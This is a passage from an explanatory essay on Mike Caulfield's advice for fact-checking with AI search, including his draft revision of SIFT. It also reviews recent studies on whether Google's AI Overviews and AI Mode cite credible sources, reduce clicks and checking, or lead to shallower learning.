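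Caulfield has compared AI Mode with AI Overviews, and he strongly prefers AI Mode. In the description of one demonstration video, he wrote that AI Overview "should be taken off the market", and that he was showing this for what felt like the hundredth time. He presented another video, from November 2025, mainly as a warning against trusting AI Overview to investigate photographs. He doesn't treat AI Mode as always reliable, and in a video about a prediction for Florida's coastline he noted that it had botched the summary. He chose these individual demonstrations himself, so they don't establish how often either product fails.

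Common Sense Media, an American organization that advises families on media, reached a similar conclusion in *Google's AI Search is failing kids*, published in July 2026. It reported that AI Mode often handled risky questions better than AI Overview did, and concluded that Google already had some of the means to make Search safer.

This preference explains how Caulfield could become more favorable towards AI search while remaining harsh about the summaries he criticized in 2024. It also leaves a practical problem, because people see the product he would withdraw whether they want it or not, but have to choose the one he recommends.

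### SIFT for AI

By November 2025, Caulfield had reduced his advice on AI to three moves, "get it in, track it down, follow up". In March 2026 he went further and drafted a revision of SIFT itself. As Caulfield, in *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, explains, the "I" no longer stands for investigating the source. The four steps are now:

- **Stop and get it in.** Put the claim into the AI in the quickest way, without worrying about a perfect prompt.
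- **Investigate the evidence.** Ask evidence-focused follow-ups and gather context.
- **Find better sources.** Ask for sources that suit the question, and for information about any you don't recognize.
- **Track it down.** Click the links and check that the AI has represented the pages fairly.

His main reason is that claims now usually reach people without a source worth checking. Platforms demote posts with outside links, newspapers charge for access, and short videos rarely cite anything. Caulfield says investigating the person behind an unsourced post is like "fact-checking the mailman". He led a team that studied Twitter posts about the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Over three days, posts on the subject from the six most-followed news sources drew 112 million views. Posts from seven accounts that existed only on Twitter drew 1.6 billion, and almost all of those accounts shared unsourced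 material.

He also expects people to find most of their links through AI within about two years, and says AI Overview is already "an LLM layer with links". He calls this a cultural loss "of staggering proportions", but thinks teachers have to prepare students for the web as it is. The old third step, finding better coverage, included both learning what others said about a claim and finding better pages, because a search engine did the two together. He made them separate steps because an AI can summarize what others said without the reader opening a page.

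Caulfield has stopped checking the stranger who posted the video, but he still wants readers to check the pages behind the AI's answer, and his last step tells them to leave the AI to do it. His approach therefore conflicts less than it first seems to with his complaint about answers that hide their sources.

The harder problem is that Caulfield says readers may stop before the later steps, because SIFT has always been "additive" and each step helps on its own. He reserves the later steps for claims that people plan to share, that have something at stake, or that have stirred strong feelings. This is sensible about how much effort people will make, and someone who has seen both sides of the Bowlero dispute is better off than someone who has read only the post. But readers who stopped early used to come away with something from outside the page, such as Wikipedia's description of its publisher.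 A reader who now stops after the second step has only the AI's account of the evidence, and may be more confident because that account looks balanced.

Some of his readers felt this difficulty, including a community college teacher using his method in class, who wrote that she always wanted to track down the source and asked if she was overthinking it. Caulfield can't yet say what her students would lose by stopping sooner. The revision is a draft, and he wishes he had the resources to test it. He also says the best results with the original SIFT came from about seven hours of teaching with a lot of practice, far more than most users of AI Mode will get.

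## What studies show about sources, checking and learning

Caulfield, Google and the critics who reject AI search disagree on some measurable questions: whether AI summaries make sourcing worse, whether people check less when they see one, and whether they learn less than they would from ordinary search. Several groups have published relevant evidence, most of it in 2025 and 2026. None set out to test Caulfield's essays, and they mostly studied AI Overviews or ChatGPT, while he recommends AI Mode.

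### Do summaries hide or worsen the sources?

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US queries through Google over 40 days in spring 2026. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them, or 13.7%. The researchers rated the credibility of websites from 0 to 1, using an index that combines expert and public judgements of news sites. Sites cited in the overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.645 for sites on the first page of results. This is partly because overviews relied less on social media and other user-generated content, which supplied 14% of their citations but 41% of first-page links.

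This is good evidence against the claim that overviews draw on worse sources than search does. But half of the queries were about sports, and the index leaves out many company-owned sites, so it can't show how often an answer about shoes relies on a shoe company's site.

On average, nearly 30% of the sites an overview cited did not appear on the first page of results. These sites scored slightly higher for credibility than the cited sites that did appear there. One likely reason for their absence is query fan-out, since a page can rank well for one of the related searches the model runs without ranking for the original query. Their absence isn't suspicious in itself, but a reader who scans the results page, as Caulfield teaches, won't see every source used in the answer.

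Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found even less overlap. In December 2025 they ran 11,500 queries through Google search, AI Overviews and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. On average, only 18% of the pages returned for a query by either the overview or ordinary search appeared in both. This figure is lower partly because they matched individual pages, while Xu and colleagues matched whole websites. The overlap between AI Overviews and Gemini was lower still, at 11%.

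Ordinary search was also more likely than AI Overviews to link to popular websites and government or educational institutions. Its top result came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 53% of queries, compared with 40% for the first source in an overview. Popularity is only a rough guide to reliability, and the differences in credibility were small where Grossman and colleagues could measure them. For questions about American politicians, 11.4% of the rated sources in overviews had questionable credibility, compared with 10.6% in ordinary search. Xu and colleagues note that an earlier study by Aral, Li and Zuo, which used coarser ratings, found less credible sources in overviews. The result seems to depend on the queries and the ratings, and these findings don't show that overviews consistently use worse sources.

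AI Overviews are less stable than ordinary search results. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice, the two overviews shared 66% of their sources, while the two sets of ordinary results shared 78%. Changing "what is" to "what's" could also alter an overview's sources and text. This fits Caulfield's experience with the fake photograph of Shirley Slade, which AI Mode usually but not always identified.

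They also found an overview that named Jake Paul the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua that hadn't happened yet. It cited several pages, but the only one that reported a win for Paul was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. A year and a half after the answer about eating rocks, Google's AI still sometimes presented jokes as fact.

### How often the cited pages support the answer

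A credible source is little help if it doesn't support the overview's claims. Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each one with the full text of the cited pages. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked proper support. For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about the remaining 1.4%. One overview included the claim that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

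The 11% is an upper limit because the researchers didn't read cited social media pages, and some weather pages had changed by the time they checked them. If the social media pages supported every claim they could have, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Nearly 95% of health claims were supported, which was better than average. But overviews that cited more credible sources were barely more faithful to those sources, so Google can't solve this problem just by citing better websites.

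Oumi, an AI start-up, reported much worse results from tests it ran for *The New York Times*. It tested overviews on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions from OpenAI, in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Oumi found that accuracy had improved, with about 91% of the newer overviews giving the correct answer. However, The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers without full support from their linked sources rose from 37% to 56%. Only 39% of the newer overviews were both correct and fully supported. Of the individual claims, 67% had support.

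Much of the gap between 67% and the 89% in the other study may come from differences in method. Oumi compared each claim only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so it could mark a claim as unsupported when the evidence was further down the same page. Its questions were also harder and more obscure than most trending searches. Google said the study had "serious holes", and objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on Google's corrected version. This largely answers the complaint about errors, but not the one about realistic searches. Oumi also has a commercial interest, because it offers a platform for building models like the one it used to check the claims.

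The full-page comparison is closer to what a person would find by following Caulfield's advice to track a claim down. They would usually find support for the claim somewhere, but they might have to look through several pages, because the median overview cited eight. His complaint that overviews hide whose claims they contain is therefore better supported than the stronger claim that their sources are bad.

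### Do people check less?

The Pew Research Center published the best-known figures on clicks in July 2025. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues recorded the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025, as they explain in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). The participants made 68,879 different searches, and about 18% of all searches produced an overview. When there was an overview, people clicked on an ordinary result about half as often, and they clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits.

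Pew's data can't show that overviews caused the difference, because people may be searching for different things when overviews appear. The pattern remained, though, after the researchers accounted for the length and form of the queries. The researchers reloaded the searches in April to see which had overviews, so some pages may not have matched what people saw in March.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment that deals with most of these problems. In January and February 2026, 1,065 US adults installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another group used Google as normal. The table gives the results for searches that showed an overview or would have shown one if the extension had not removed it.

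| Measure | With an overview | Without an overview |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues: visits with a click on an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Chapekis and colleagues: visits after which people stopped browsing | 26% | 16% |
| Agarwal and Sen: clicks to other websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Agarwal and Sen: searches with no click to another website | 72% | 54% |

The two groups behaved alike on searches that wouldn't have produced an overview, which is strong evidence that the overviews caused the drop in clicks. The drop came almost entirely from searches with the overview at the top of the page. Radsch's *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026) describes a later version of the study, in which links inside the overview accounted for only about 7% of the clicks to other websites.

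The experiment also weakens Google's claims that people who use overviews search more and stay longer on the pages they click. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how many searches people made. Southern (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* that the updated results also showed no measurable difference in time on site or in how often people returned to search. Participants were about equally satisfied with Google with or without overviews.

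But whether someone clicked doesn't prove whether they checked an answer. More than half of the searches without an overview also ended without a click. Sometimes people only want a simple fact, or can judge an answer by comparing it with the other results on the page. Caulfield's own technique of reading the results-page vibe doesn't require a click. People can also check by running another search, which is often part of SIFT. Those who do click may be shopping or looking for an answer rather than checking one.

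The 1% figure is more worrying, since clicking on a cited source is the most direct way to check an overview. Pew counted only the first three cited links, so the true figure may be somewhat higher, but it would have to be many times higher to suggest checking is common. The data support Caulfield's fear that people would stop at the summary, and support Emily Bender's long-term worry even more strongly.

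Wikipedia, a mainstay of Caulfield's teaching, may be losing readers too. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan that AI Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. The estimate comes from comparing English articles with versions in other languages, not from a randomized experiment, so something else may explain part of the decline.

Some evidence, however, suggests that students will check sources. In *Google AI Overviews Are Here to Stay*, Withorn describes teaching students at the University of Louisville to compare search tools in spring 2025. The students she polled found the overviews helpful and seemed likely to follow the links to check the source. But they were in a lesson about evaluating information, and they may have been describing what they meant to do rather than what they did. Withorn calls her reports "classroom anecdotes".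 They suggest that students will check when a teacher makes it part of the task, which is rather different from what they do alone.

In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found that people visited more distinct websites each week after they started using language models. However, someone who takes up a chatbot may have started a new job or project that would have led them to more websites anyway. The finding also concerns tools that people chose to use, unlike AI Overviews.

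Agarwal and Sen sent all of a third group's searches to AI Mode. This group clicked even less than ordinary Google users, with 0.36 clicks per search session compared with 0.52, and was less satisfied. Many participants dropped out or installed other extensions to get the normal results back, so the researchers treat these findings as exploratory. The result fits poorly with Caulfield's recommendation of AI Mode, though he doesn't use AI for every search. Someone who chooses AI Mode for a complicated question may have a much better experience than someone who has to use it to find a login page.

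### Do people learn less than they would from search?

Oumi's 91% accuracy rate isn't enough to answer this question, because it doesn't measure how many people would have found the right answer by searching, or what they would have understood either way. Someone who reads a correct overview might remember one fact, while someone who searches for ten minutes might learn why experts disagree, or might just read irrelevant advertisements.

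In the largest set of experiments on the subject, people who learned from AI summaries reported shallower knowledge than people who used web search, even when both had the same core facts. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran the seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants and published them in October 2025 as *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. Adding web links to the AI answers didn't remove the difference, according to the study's entry in a Stanford research repository. Melumad and Yun argued that people develop shallower knowledge from AI summaries because they don't have to find sources and put the information together themselves.

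People aren't always good judges of how much they have learned, so the ratings by outsiders are more convincing. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes how 1,501 evaluators read advice that participants had written after using AI or web search. Without knowing which was which, the evaluators found the advice based on AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

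This supports the argument that readers who are given a summary lose the benefit of summarizing for themselves, which was part of Caulfield's complaint about the plantar fasciitis answer. It also counts against his later, tentative preference for AI. But PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that the participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. People with a painful foot might put more effort into using either tool.

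A smaller experiment, *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), was less conclusive. Participants learned about a topic with either ChatGPT or Google, then took a knowledge test. The ChatGPT group scored lower overall, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). The Google group did significantly better on two questions that required people to apply or evaluate what they had learned, including one about reading a nutrition label. Chance could explain some of this, because the researchers compared the groups on each question separately and the sample was small. The study adds only a little support to Melumad and Yun's finding.

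These experiments don't fully test Caulfield's approach, because they compared AI and search more generally, and his case for AI Mode depends on follow-ups that focus on evidence. To test it, researchers could teach one group to use those follow-ups and another to search well, then ask both to explain the state of the debate. Adding untrained groups, one for each tool, would show how much of any benefit came from the teaching.

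Caulfield originally hoped that AI summaries would reduce cognitive load. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, found that language models reduced the mental effort of students researching a scientific question, but also the depth of their research. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Rolon-Merette and colleagues in which Google's AI Overviews did not reduce cognitive workload, although people considered them useful. Agarwal and Sen's participants likewise found it about as easy to get information without overviews.

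AI summaries can also change people's views. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock results pages on four publicly debated topics. Those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position, compared with people who saw no summary. The effect on attitudes was stronger when the summary was at the top of the page. Changing your mind can be a reasonable response to new information, but Grossman and colleagues found that a third of overviews on debate questions opened with a yes or a no, much like the verdict Caulfield had removed from his own prompt.

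AI looks better for practical decisions. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to compare products using either an AI search tool or a traditional search engine. The AI users finished faster, made fewer queries and enjoyed the experience more. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the AI gave reliable information, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Accuracy therefore matters a great deal when people use AI to make choices, even if we can't judge from it which tool teaches them more.

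In a second experiment, the researchers highlighted in color the parts of the AI's answers that might be wrong. People noticed substantially more of the errors and made better decisions, and the highlighting had little effect on the other things the researchers measured. This gives some support to Caulfield's view that platforms should do more to prompt users to check. Google instead puts the same general warning under every AI answer, which The Decoder quotes as "AI responses may include mistakes."
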